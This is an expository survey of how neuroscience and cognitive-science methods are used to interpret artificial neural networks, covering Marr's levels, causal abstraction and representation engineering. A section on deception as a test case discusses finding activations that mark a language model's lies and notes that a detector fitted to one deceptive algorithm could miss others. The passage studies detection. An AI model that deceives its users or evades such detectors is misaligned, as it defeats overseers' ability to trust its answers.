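# Interpreting artificial neural networks by analogy with brains and minds

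## What is compared, and what counts as understanding it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating elements with weighted connections between them. Engineers supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognise faces or transcribe speech. Because engineers do not write the rules a network follows, nobody can simply look up why it gives a particular output. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out.

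Many people who interpret artificial neural networks borrow methods from neuroscience and from cognitive science, which treats thought as information processing. They record the activity of individual units, damage parts of a network to see which abilities suffer, and give it tests that psychologists devised for children. Whether they are right to do so depends on how alike brains and networks are, and on what researchers count as understanding a network.

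### Units, layers and training

The basic element is a unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Take a unit with inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.1. The sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the unit outputs 0.9, which is called its activation. If the first and last inputs drop to zero, the sum becomes −0.3 and the unit outputs 0.

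Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier one as input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, and you can also picture this vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

Now suppose the right output for those inputs was 1. Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, with larger shifts for weights whose inputs were larger. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.61, −0.395 and 0.32 and the bias to −0.09, and the same inputs then give about 0.96. In a network of many layers, the error is measured only at the final output, so an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from there to compute how much each weight contributed to it.

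A language model needs a few more parts. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model gives each token a vector, then modifies the vectors in a series of blocks. Every block contains ordinary layers of units and attention heads, which bring in information from other words. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates attention with the sentence "We were sitting on the river bank". The head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies the query of "bank" with the keys of the other tokens to get their scores, and "river" scores high. The output at "bank" therefore contains a large share of the value vector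 of "river", which helps distinguish the riverside from the financial institution. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most of its training consists of predicting that token on very large amounts of text.

### What networks share with nervous systems, and what they lack

Brains and artificial neural networks have real but rather general similarities. Both have many fairly simple elements, both learn by changing the connections between those elements, and in both a single percept or word involves activity in many of them. The comparison is more specific for vision. Craver notes in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that the successive layers of an image-recognition network are thought to correspond to successive regions of the ventral visual system, the part of the brain that handles object recognition. Craver also notes that such networks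 can predict how visual neurons behave in new cases.

Brains and artificial networks also differ in many ways. A nerve cell sends spikes, brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter, while an artificial unit passes on a single number. Brains contain many types of cell, and chemicals such as dopamine change how whole populations of them work; a standard network has neither. Solinsky and Pakhomov add that learning in nerve cells is far more varied than backpropagation, and they cite a 2021 estimate that it can take a thousand artificial neurons to imitate a single biological one. They suspect that this ratio is why nobody has managed to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. But at that ratio the simulation would need only about 300,000 units, which current hardware can easily handle. The obstacle is more probably what biologists have yet to measure about those cells.

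A language model also has no body, no senses, no biological ancestors and, in a single pass over a text, no sense of time. Conventional networks lack true inheritance and developmental constraints, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), so researchers would have to rework the comparative methods of evolutionary neuroscience substantially before applying them. Widespread activity in a brain also uses more energy, which favors keeping a computation concentrated, as *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* observes. Ordinary networks lack this pressure, which makes them harder to interpret than their simple parts would suggest. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites evidence that their representations (the patterns of activation that carry information the system uses) are denser and more tangled than the brain's.

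### An experimenter with access to everything

A neuroscientist can record only a tiny share of an animal's neurons, the recordings are noisy, and the same conditions never recur exactly. Someone who studies an artificial network can record every unit on any number of inputs, repeat a run exactly, copy the whole network, and change one weight while holding the rest fixed. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists such advantages in a note called *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. He argues that because all the weights are available, a patient reader can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights of the network". Image networks also take less work to understand than their size suggests, because many units are copies of one another that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. Methods that neuroscientists developed to draw conclusions from scarce,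 noisy data are much less needed here.

Researchers have complete access to artificial networks but still do not fully understand them. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) observes that we know the exact mathematical function a network computes and still feel there is more to know. She takes this as a sign that we have some further goal for which the network remains opaque. On her account, whether something is a black box always depends on the question we are asking. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about language models, whose abilities still surprise the people who build them even though the hardware, matrix multiplications and training objective are all familiar.

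Understanding a network is hard partly because of the number of experiments it can require. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, cites proofs that in the worst case, fully describing a network's circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable operation) takes a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of units, because one may have to silence every subset. Fifty units have about a quadrillion subsets. Real networks may be easier than the worst case, but experimenters can't rely on testing every subset. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* therefore compares a pretrained model to a mouse or a fruit fly more than to a scientist's hand-made theory, because the model is complex, nobody built it to test a hypothesis, and someone must first discover how it works.

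### Resemblance in function and resemblance in structure

People call a network "brain-like" if it resembles a brain in structure or in function, and a good deal of the dispute about the analogy comes from confusing the two. A network with spiking units, several cell types and wiring copied from the cortex would resemble a brain in structure, but it might recognise nothing. A network of plain units that names the objects in photographs as well as people do resembles a brain in function.

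Two systems can give the same answers by different procedures, so functional resemblance comes in degrees. A model that sorts animals from inanimate objects may have formed an abstract category of animals, or it may rely on the backgrounds that usually appear with them in its training pictures. Thompson discusses an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who showed that image-recognition networks of the late 2010s relied mostly on texture, whereas humans rely on shape, a difference that hardly shows on ordinary photographs.

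Philosophers of science disagree about how much structure two systems must share before an explanation of one tells us anything about the other. One school holds that a computational model explains a brain only if the model's variables correspond to identifiable parts of the brain's mechanism, and the causal relations among the variables correspond to what those parts do. A network that merely behaves like a person would then explain nothing about people until someone had matched its variables to parts of the brain. Thompson leans toward a weaker requirement, drawing on the philosopher Stinson, who holds that a network and a brain need not be especially alike so long as both are instances of the same kind of mechanism.

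A case from neuroscience favours Stinson. Nerve cells with very different molecular details can respond to an input current in the same characteristic way. Theorists explain this by showing that the models of all these cells reduce to one short set of equations. The explanation works because it leaves out the details that differ, but it covers only what the cells have in common, and it required a proof that the models reduce to those equations.

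The debate is usually about networks as models of brains, but the same test applies when researchers use findings about brains to understand networks. A finding about the cortex carries over to a language model only if the model shares whatever the finding depends on. A finding that depends on the timing of spikes will not carry over, but one that depends only on the task and on learning through many small changes to connections may, which has to be checked case by case.

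### Four things called understanding

The word "interpretability" means different things in AI and neuroscience. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, write that AI researchers want to know how a model's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists want components that correspond to something in the brain, such as a particular area or the feedback from higher areas to lower ones. An engineer may therefore know exactly how a unit affects the output even if nothing in the brain is found to match it. Kar and colleagues conclude that the two efforts can proceed in parallel and independently.

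In the AI sense, people claim to understand a network on at least four grounds: they have located a function, described how the network carries it out, predicted what the network will do in new cases, or changed its behaviour on purpose. Someone studying a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, could easily do one of these without being able to do the others.

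A researcher can locate the function by finding the parts it depends on. The usual tools are ablation, which switches a part off, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. If the model's answer changes, the part matters. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many studies stop there and call the result a mechanism without saying what the part does. The location can also be wrong. *Trading places* describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention ties a function to a set of units that is not responsible for it.

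To explain how the model does it, one has to describe the steps. Vilas and colleagues sketch one possible set of steps for factual recall. In simplified form, the model raises the scores of words associated with France (Paris, Lyon, wine), raises the scores of words associated with capitals (Paris, Rome, Tokyo), combines the two lists and outputs the word with the highest total. This description belongs to the algorithmic level in the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, between what a system computes and which physical parts carry out the computation.

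Thompson's survey of philosophical theories describes several kinds of explanation that could count as understanding a network. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and how they interact. A functional one breaks an ability into simpler abilities and may leave the parts unidentified. A minimal-model explanation shows why many different systems behave alike, as with the nerve cells above. An ability can also be explained by its history, as machine learning researchers often do when they cite the training data and the objective. Thompson advises stating the question together with its scope, because a good answer to "Why does this model answer Paris?" may be useless for "Why do language models acquire facts at all?", and vice versa. She also separates these kinds of explanation from the aim of making AI "explainable" to its users, who may want a justification that meets human norms more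 than a true causal account.

Prediction can succeed without any of these. *Trading places* gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and also causes headaches, so an algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches, even though removing the headache with a painkiller doesn't affect the relief. Some neuroscientists openly accept prediction without understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI models are helping to understand and control the brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf describes his approach as gathering more data to "build models where we might not actually understand the internal mechanisms". Thompson warns that statistical language adds to the confusion, because saying that a model "explains" much of the variance in a recording means only that the model predicts it.

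Developers can also control a model's behaviour without being able to describe how the model produces it. They routinely have people rate a model's outputs and then train it further towards the preferred ones, which changes its behaviour although nobody knows which internal steps have changed. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare this to treating the symptoms of influenza with acetaminophen. Conversely, Vilas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in which knowing where a model carried a fact did not lead to effective editing of it.

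A correct description of a model should let us predict where the model will fail on untried prompts and which intervention will produce which change, so prediction and control are good tests of a description. Some such test is necessary because the feeling of having understood is a poor guide. Thompson quotes Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often "indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

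### The objection to the word "neuron"

Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that two borrowed words, "vector" from physics and "neuron" from biology, held back early attempts to interpret language models. The words encouraged researchers to assume that each unit must stand for something, because in physics each position in a vector has a meaning, such as height or depth, and a nerve cell is an object that one can touch and measure.

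Often a single unit does not correspond to a single concept. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite work from 2024 on the image classifier ResNet50, where one unit responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. They offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a layer with three units encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). One can re-encode "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" as (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" as (6, −2.5, 1), and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. The network's outward behaviour stays exactly the same, but every unit now helps encode all three concepts.

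As they acknowledge, the argument holds strictly only where no nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, since such a function gives the individual units a special status. ResNet50 applies one just before the layer in question, so free re-encoding cannot fully explain the lipstick and the boars. Superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units, is another possible explanation. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a single unit is the natural thing to interpret.

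It is less clear that biology is to blame. Vilas and colleagues report that neuroscientists, too, rarely find a one-to-one match between neural parts and their functions, and that large projects to map the brain's wiring disappointed people who expected the maps to yield explanations. Anyone who read that literature would have been warned of both problems. Early interpretability work imported one picture of the brain, which neuroscientists themselves dispute.

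Vilas and colleagues also give the more general reply. Both fields try to work out which capacities a complex system has, how it carries them out, and how to explain this in terms a human can follow. They face similar obstacles and have similar ways around them, so they can share methods even though the systems are made of different things. Solinsky and Pakhomov's own experiments fit this reply rather well. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a short list of more readable features, to find features that accompany plural nouns in a small language model. When they removed those features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. They also found that more features accompany plural nouns than affect the verb. A neuroscientist would recognise both the procedure and the caution that a signal may accompany a function without causing it, and neither requires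 a unit to resemble a nerve cell.

If the two fields share their problems, as the reply holds, they also share their failures. *Trading places* notes that the standard tools of neuroscience have been known for nearly a decade to miss how even modestly complex computational circuits work. The reply also applies only to methods that rely on the common problem. Switching off a part and watching the result assumes very little about what the part is, but inferring a part's role from its counterpart in a related species assumes common descent, which conventional networks do not have.

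## Arguments for explaining a network at several levels

If a researcher switches off part of a network and an ability disappears, the researcher learns that the ability depends on that part, but not what the part does or what procedure it belongs to. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in the 1970s and early 1980s that these are separate questions and that understanding an information-processing system requires answering each of them. Several groups have since proposed using his scheme to interpret artificial networks.

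He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain the scheme with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The register adds prices because customers owe the sum. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes. A register that uses decimal numerals adds the rightmost digits first and carries to the next column, while one that uses Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The implementation level covers which physical parts perform those steps, which could be gears or silicon.

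Answering a question at one level leaves questions at the other levels open. You can't infer which numeral system the register uses from the fact that it adds, because the totals are the same in every system. But you might be able to infer it from the register's mistakes. If carrying is broken, a decimal register gives 32 for 27 + 15, while a binary register gives 20.

### Deception as a test case

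He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by a language model. At the computational level, they ask what would count as lying, what function deception serves in the model's overall behaviour, and which inputs and internal states decide whether the model lies or answers truthfully. A false answer is not necessarily a lie, since the model may be mistaken. They would write down criteria, build tests that cover many situations, vary the prompts, training data and architecture, and try to predict when a given model will deceive.

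At the algorithmic level, the questions are how the model represents the true state of the world, how it represents the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two to produce an output. A researcher could look for layers whose activations separate deceptive answers from honest ones, then trace how a trigger in the prompt moves the activations from one group towards the other. Another question is whether a model has one algorithm for all its deceptions or several. If it has several, a lie detector fitted to one could miss the others.

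Explaining deception at the implementation level means finding which units, layers and attention heads carry it out, and whether they are grouped together or spread through the model. Research on human deception has reached about this stage. Neuroscientists have found regions of the prefrontal cortex that are active during deception, but they still debate whether those regions cause it.

In 2024 He and colleagues judged that most interpretability research had worked on implementation, some of it on algorithms, and relatively little on the computational level. Neglecting the computational level could cause problems in studying deception. Suppose someone collects lies from a model that is playing a bluffing game and finds activations that mark them. Those activations might represent lying, fiction, or games, and more work on the units won't settle which unless someone has first defined deception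 and gathered cases of it outside games.

### How an answer at one level narrows the search at another

Knowing what a system computes lets us discard every algorithm that computes something else, and knowing its parts lets us discard algorithms that those parts cannot run. Both He and colleagues and Vilas and colleagues emphasize this point, which they call mutual constraint.

In the study of object recognition, findings about behaviour and findings about the brain have each guided research on the other. According to He and colleagues, early behavioural experiments found many visual abilities in people and animals. Brain recordings then showed that one pathway (the ventral stream) was more involved in recognising objects and another (the dorsal stream) in tracking motion and location. Guided by this division, researchers returned to behaviour and described a narrower ability, which was recognising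 a simple object in the centre of view very quickly, whatever its size or rotation. The speed suggested that signals make a single pass through the ventral stream, with little time for feedback. This limited the possible algorithms, and researchers now describe the pass as an "untangling" that moves the patterns for different objects into separable regions of activity space.

Vilas and colleagues report that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but understood the role of each structure better only after someone proposed a higher-level explanation, a series of computational steps that the structures might carry out.

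With language models, the architecture constrains explanations from below. Theorists have proved that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve certain classes of problem in a single pass. A description of an ability is wrong if it requires the model to do so, however well it fits the outputs seen so far. The training objective constrains explanations from above. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so 2023 work on how they solve simple ciphers, cited by He and colleagues, suggests thinking of them as searching for probable words rather than looking for an abstract decoding circuit. If that is right, they should make more errors when the hidden message is an unlikely sentence, which anyone can check without examining the model's internals.

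### A part with an effect is not yet a mechanism

Philosophers of science usually define a mechanism as a set of parts, their activities, and the organisation in space and time by which they produce something. Vilas and colleagues argue that, by this definition, studies that only locate a part report incomplete mechanisms, as do studies that map a whole circuit without breaking it down into a sequence of steps.

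Cutting a cash register's power cable stops it from adding, so the cable has a causal effect on addition, but it does not do the adding. Vilas and colleagues, citing Craver, note that words such as "encodes", "represents" and "produces" can hide this difference because they name an activity without describing how it happens.

Vilas and colleagues' own example of a fuller explanation is factual recall, which they define as completing a triple by supplying the attribute (Paris) for a given subject (France) and relation (capital). They add a level between the algorithm, which adds up word scores, and its implementation. This level, which Marr included in an early version of his scheme and later authors dropped, lists the basic operations from which the algorithm is built. For factual recall they propose a key-value memory, a collection of paired vectors in which the key responds to a pattern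 in the input and the value adds the associated information. A layer of ordinary units could implement this, with the keys in its first set of weights and the values in its second.

This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that some vectors in the first set of weights will respond strongly to the word "France" and that the matching vectors in the second set will raise the scores of things associated with France. The claim that certain layers matter for facts yields no prediction this specific, and Vilas and colleagues suspect that such gaps are one reason why attempts to edit located facts have gone wrong. They also want researchers to ask how likely their method would be to show that the mechanism was absent if it were. An untrained network is a useful comparison, since a method that finds the mechanism there too cannot distinguish networks that have it from networks that don't.

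Few studies fully meet this standard. Vilas and colleagues accept explanations with gaps as sketches that later work can fill in, but they object to presenting a sketch as a complete explanation.

### Dividing the network, and what behaviour can tell

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, though many researchers hope to find one. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a simple activity in one explanation and a mechanism with ion channels as its parts in another, and neither explanation is more real. They think the same is true of networks, and that the best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

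Williams and colleagues give feature splitting as an example. The settings of a sparse autoencoder determine how many features it finds and how specific they are. For instance, one setting might give a single feature for dogs, and another a feature for each breed. Researchers have treated this as a defect of the method, but Williams and colleagues reply that it's a defect only if the network has a single correct list of features. I find this persuasive when the goal is to explain a particular behaviour.

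It is less reassuring to an auditor who needs to know whether a list of features omits anything dangerous, because that question has a right answer.

Williams and colleagues also object to contrasting "mechanistic" methods with "behavioural" ones. Researchers first use behaviour to identify what there is to explain. They can then use it as evidence about the mechanism, provided that they do more than score right answers and also examine edge cases, breakdowns and errors typical of a particular algorithm, such as the 32 and the 20 from the two faulty registers. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) goes further and treats changing a prompt as a causal intervention, like activation patching but on the model's input instead of its internal activations.

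Shared errors are much stronger evidence than shared successes that a model and people use the same steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to commentators who point out that a model that matches human language behavior at the computational level may still process sentences by quite different steps.

### Starting from behaviour or starting from parts

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about which level of explanation to start with. Marr wanted to start at the top. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) retells his example of bird flight. Aerodynamics and lift explain why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. Marr thought the study of flight should start with aerodynamics, since feathers make little sense to someone who doesn't know what they are for. The neuroscientist John Krakauer and his co-authors agreed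 in 2017, arguing that "higher-level concepts are needed to understand neuronal results".

György Buzsáki, also a neuroscientist, argues the opposite. Most of our words for behaviour, such as "memory", are older than neuroscience and need not each correspond to a mechanism in the brain. Buzsáki would first document what neurons do, then ask what functions they could serve. His objection has more force for language models, because words like "planning" and "deception" were made for humans, and models are less like us than other people's brains are. Although He and colleagues share the worry about reading human traits into models, they propose studying behaviour more carefully before anyone looks inside.

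In AI, Chris Olah has argued for working from the bottom up. Vilas and colleagues describe his approach as studying models without prior theories, by taking the network apart into its smallest elements, observing and perturbing them, and building up from there. His reason was that researchers who looked for concepts they had chosen beforehand had sometimes found them where other explanations fitted the data equally well. The approach also has some encouraging precedents in neuroscience, where researchers discovered edge detectors in the visual cortex and place cells and grid cells in the navigation system by mapping what individual cells respond to.

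Vilas and colleagues reply that nobody works without assumptions. Researchers must choose which components to record, which inputs to show and what counts as a response, and then interpret the results. Vilas and colleagues add that this kind of work tends to start with small networks and simple tasks, and may not scale to the abilities people care about.

Their historical evidence is the disappointing results from connectomes, the complete maps of a nervous system's connections that projects such as the Human Connectome Project set out to make. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who concluded in 2021 that the approach had "overpromised and underdelivered". The full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* did not suffice to explain its behaviour, as He and colleagues point out. Part of the trouble is that different wiring can produce the same function, and the chemicals present can change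 what a given wiring does.

This counts only partly against Olah. An artificial network has no such chemicals, and researchers have complete access to it, which the worm's diagram did not give them. The connectomes show that a wiring map alone doesn't explain behaviour, but Olah's programme doesn't depend on a map being enough, since it involves observing and perturbing the network. But the many-to-many relation between wiring and function affects artificial networks too. Vilas and colleagues conclude that researchers have to work from both ends at once, and the history of object recognition supports them, because work from each end repeatedly corrected work from the other.

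### Causal abstraction, a test for claims about algorithms

A claim that a network runs a certain algorithm needs a test, whether the analysis started from the highest level or the lowest. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces such a test using the example of a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a certain group of units, and then adds *c*.

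Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it stores the sum of the first two in a particular group of neurons before adding the third. On (1, 2, 3), the group should store 3 and the network should output 6. We then run the network on (4, 5, 6), where the stored sum should be 9, and record the group's activations. Finally, we run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. If it still outputs 6, it doesn't use whatever the group holds. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching with a predicted result. It gives us more evidence than a probe, a small program trained to read information out of activations, because a probe may succeed on information that the network never uses.

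The choice of numbers matters more than one might think. An output of 12 fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if the group held *a* + *c* or *b* + *c*, because 4, 5 and 6 each exceed their counterparts by exactly three. Taking the activations from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the group holds | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (4, 6, 9) |
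|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 10 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |

Even an output of 13 doesn't show that the group holds the sum of *a* and *b*, because a group that held the two numbers separately would also give 13. One also has to check whether it's possible to swap *a* without *b*. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets up rival hypotheses of this sort for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10. In one hypothesis the three numbers are still separate, in each of three others a different pair has been added, and in the last the sum is complete. Testing each hypothesis at every layer shows how far the calculation has got by that layer.

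The general theory is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. One needs a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, the following must hold:

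τ(Run(network with *i*)) = Run(algorithm with ω(*i*))

In the example, *i* overwrites the group of units, ω(*i*) sets the stored sum to 9, and both sides equal 12. Real networks seldom match the algorithm's prediction on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps that do, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this share as a measure of how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

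A variable in the algorithm need not correspond to a single unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task from animal psychology in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) is also the relation in the second. The obvious algorithm determines the relation in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network built by hand, two units can together represent the relation in a pair. One computes *x* − *y* and the other *y* − *x*, each replacing negative results with zero, so their activations are equal only when *x* and *y* are. When Geiger and other co-authors examined a network that had learned the task by training, they found no such groups of units. They found the algorithm after rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions in the space and involved many units.

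### How much freedom the translation may have

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, not just a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on a task where the model must complete "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". With a flexible enough translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. A natural reading is that the translation had learned to do the task, which the network couldn't do.

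Restricting the translation to linear functions, such as rotations, avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that violate this assumption. They knew of no trained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear translations may miss structure in the network, while unrestricted ones find structure that isn't there.

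Geiger and colleagues accept that on a minimal definition the random network implements the algorithm, because someone could in principle use the translation to control the network, but they deny that this explains much. We want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in untried cases. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by the general algorithm, she should also manage it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A translation that is fitted to shapes and faces and unrelated to how the system works gives us no reason to expect the system to manage arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that variables located by linear translation help predict how a language model handles new variants of a task, such as a price comparison with the price in Turkish lira.

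A high score on the inputs used to find the translation is weak evidence of an algorithm, and correct predictions on new kinds of input are much better evidence.

### Whether a trained network must have an algorithm

An engineer designed the algorithm in a cash register, but nobody designed steps into a trained network, and it may not contain any that we could state separately from its weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play, with Go, where unbeatable play needs a great many rules, including a long tail of rules that each matter only a little. If a network's skill is like Go, a full statement of its algorithm might be hardly shorter than the list of its weights.

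One proposal is to understand networks mainly through how they learn, since the code that defines and trains an object-recognition network can fit in under 100 lines. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the same idea but notes that the training data are far from compact. Another limitation is that the code and data can explain why networks of a certain kind come to recognise dogs, but not why a particular network mistook a particular dog for a wolf.

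The line between what a network computes and the algorithm it uses can also be unclear. He and colleagues give the example of image networks that rely on texture. One can say that these networks compute the same thing as human vision, namely what object is in the picture, but use a different algorithm based on texture. One can equally say that they compute something else, namely which object has this texture. He and colleagues add that the line between algorithm and implementation may be less clear in artificial networks than in brains, because a brain's many kinds of cells and chemicals offer more ways to implement one algorithm than an artificial network's simple units do.

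Errors cause a similar difficulty. A network might follow the two-pairs algorithm on every input but one. Geiger and colleagues point out that it would then perfectly implement a second algorithm, which is the first with the exception written in. We can say that the network misrepresented the odd pair and made a mistake only if we prefer the first algorithm, and we would prefer it because it's simpler and probably a better guide to new cases.

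There are reasons to expect separable algorithms at least some of the time. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that uses interchange interventions during training to make a network's internal structure match a chosen algorithm. This shows that networks can have separable algorithms, but it is little evidence that ordinary training produces them. For ordinary training, Geiger and colleagues argue that a learner under pressure to generalise benefits from finding a compact method. They cite evidence that some networks first memorise answers, then start to generalise as algorithmic structure appears inside them. Sutter and colleagues' experiments also support this view, because simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training went on.

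A trained network need not have an algorithm that we can separate from its implementation, and the same model can have one for some abilities but not others. Addition and same-or-different judgements are favourable cases because short algorithms for them exist and researchers knew what to look for. Reasoning and conversation may be more like playing Go. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, as of July 2026 mechanistic methods had given only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level cognitive abilities.

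## Rival accounts: circuits, population patterns, symbols and associations

Even when a network has an algorithm, researchers disagree about how to describe it. They can follow signals from one unit or attention head to the next, or treat the activations of thousands of units as one pattern and study how it changes. Neuroscientists have the same disagreement about brains. Cognitive scientists have an older disagreement about whether a mind works by rearranging symbols or by forming associations, and the success of language models has reopened it.

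### Specific neurons or patterns across many neurons

The physiologist Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing which nerve cells excite or inhibit which others. The circuit view, also called Sherringtonian, holds that an explanation of thinking will look much the same. The population view is also called Hopfieldian, after the physicist John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network can store a memory as a stable pattern of activity across its units. This view explains thought in terms of the space of possible patterns and how activity moves through it.

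Both sides accept that single neurons matter and that many neurons act together, but they disagree about what an explanation should include. A window breaks because a fast ball hits brittle glass. The arrangement of the molecules explains why the glass is brittle, but an explanation of why the window broke can leave it out. Proponents of the population view think individual neurons and their connections can be left out in the same way, while proponents of the circuit view think they belong in the explanation, as the ball does.

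In one well-known experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift left or right while the rest move randomly, and then looks in the direction of the drift. A circuit account explains the choice by the role of each neuron. Neurons in a motion area respond to the drift and send signals to neurons in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence until the total for one direction reaches a threshold. But many of those parietal neurons don't add up evidence individually, although their combined activity reflects the running total. A population account therefore describes the combined activity as a point that moves along one axis as evidence accumulates, until it reaches a region that corresponds to a choice.

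There is also a geometric argument for the population view. Suppose an animal must respond to a light or a tone, but not to both together. If *x* is 1 when the light is on and *y* is 1 when the tone is on, the four cases are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates the middle two from the others. A third coordinate, *z*, that is 1 only when both stimuli are present makes them separable, because *x* + *y* − 2*z* is 1 in the two cases that call for a response and 0 in the others. Neurons that respond to combinations of stimuli supply extra dimensions of this kind. When monkeys had to remember sequences of pictures, their prefrontal activity varied along fewer independent dimensions on the trials they got wrong, which explains the errors by a property of the population that no single neuron has.

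A defender of circuits can reply that a single suitably wired neuron can follow the light-or-tone rule, and that experimenters have seen human cortical cells do something similar. But every combination would need its own wiring, which soon becomes impractical.

The population view has difficulties too. Grid cells, which fire when an animal reaches points on a regular lattice in its surroundings, look like single neurons with clear functions, and the brain's areas have very specific wiring. Defenders answer that the population's patterns shape what the cells do, and that the wiring explains the patterns but not the thought. But CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a workshop proposal for a computational neuroscience conference, lists several things the population view had yet to incorporate, including the different functions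 of cell types and the mechanisms that produce the spaces.

Supporters also count it as an advantage that any circuit can be redescribed as a point moving through a space, while some systems may have no useful description as a circuit. This generality is also a weakness, because we can't learn which system we have from a form of description that fits every system.

### The same choice in language models

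Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took this distinction from the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer and brought it into AI in *Representation Engineering*. They matched the circuit view with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a network into components and connections. They found no counterpart to the population view in machine learning, and proposed representation engineering to fill the gap.

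One method for reading a model resembles a brain-imaging study. The researcher writes prompts that differ in the property being studied, for example by telling the model to be honest in some and dishonest in others. The researcher then records the activations and fits a linear model to find a direction in activation space that tracks the difference. To estimate the model's honesty on a new text, the researcher measures how far the text's activations lie along this direction. For a concept such as probability, the prompt asks the model to consider how much of the concept a passage contains, and the researcher records the activations as the model is about to answer. The method can work without human labels, which would help with concepts that people cannot label reliably. Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs.

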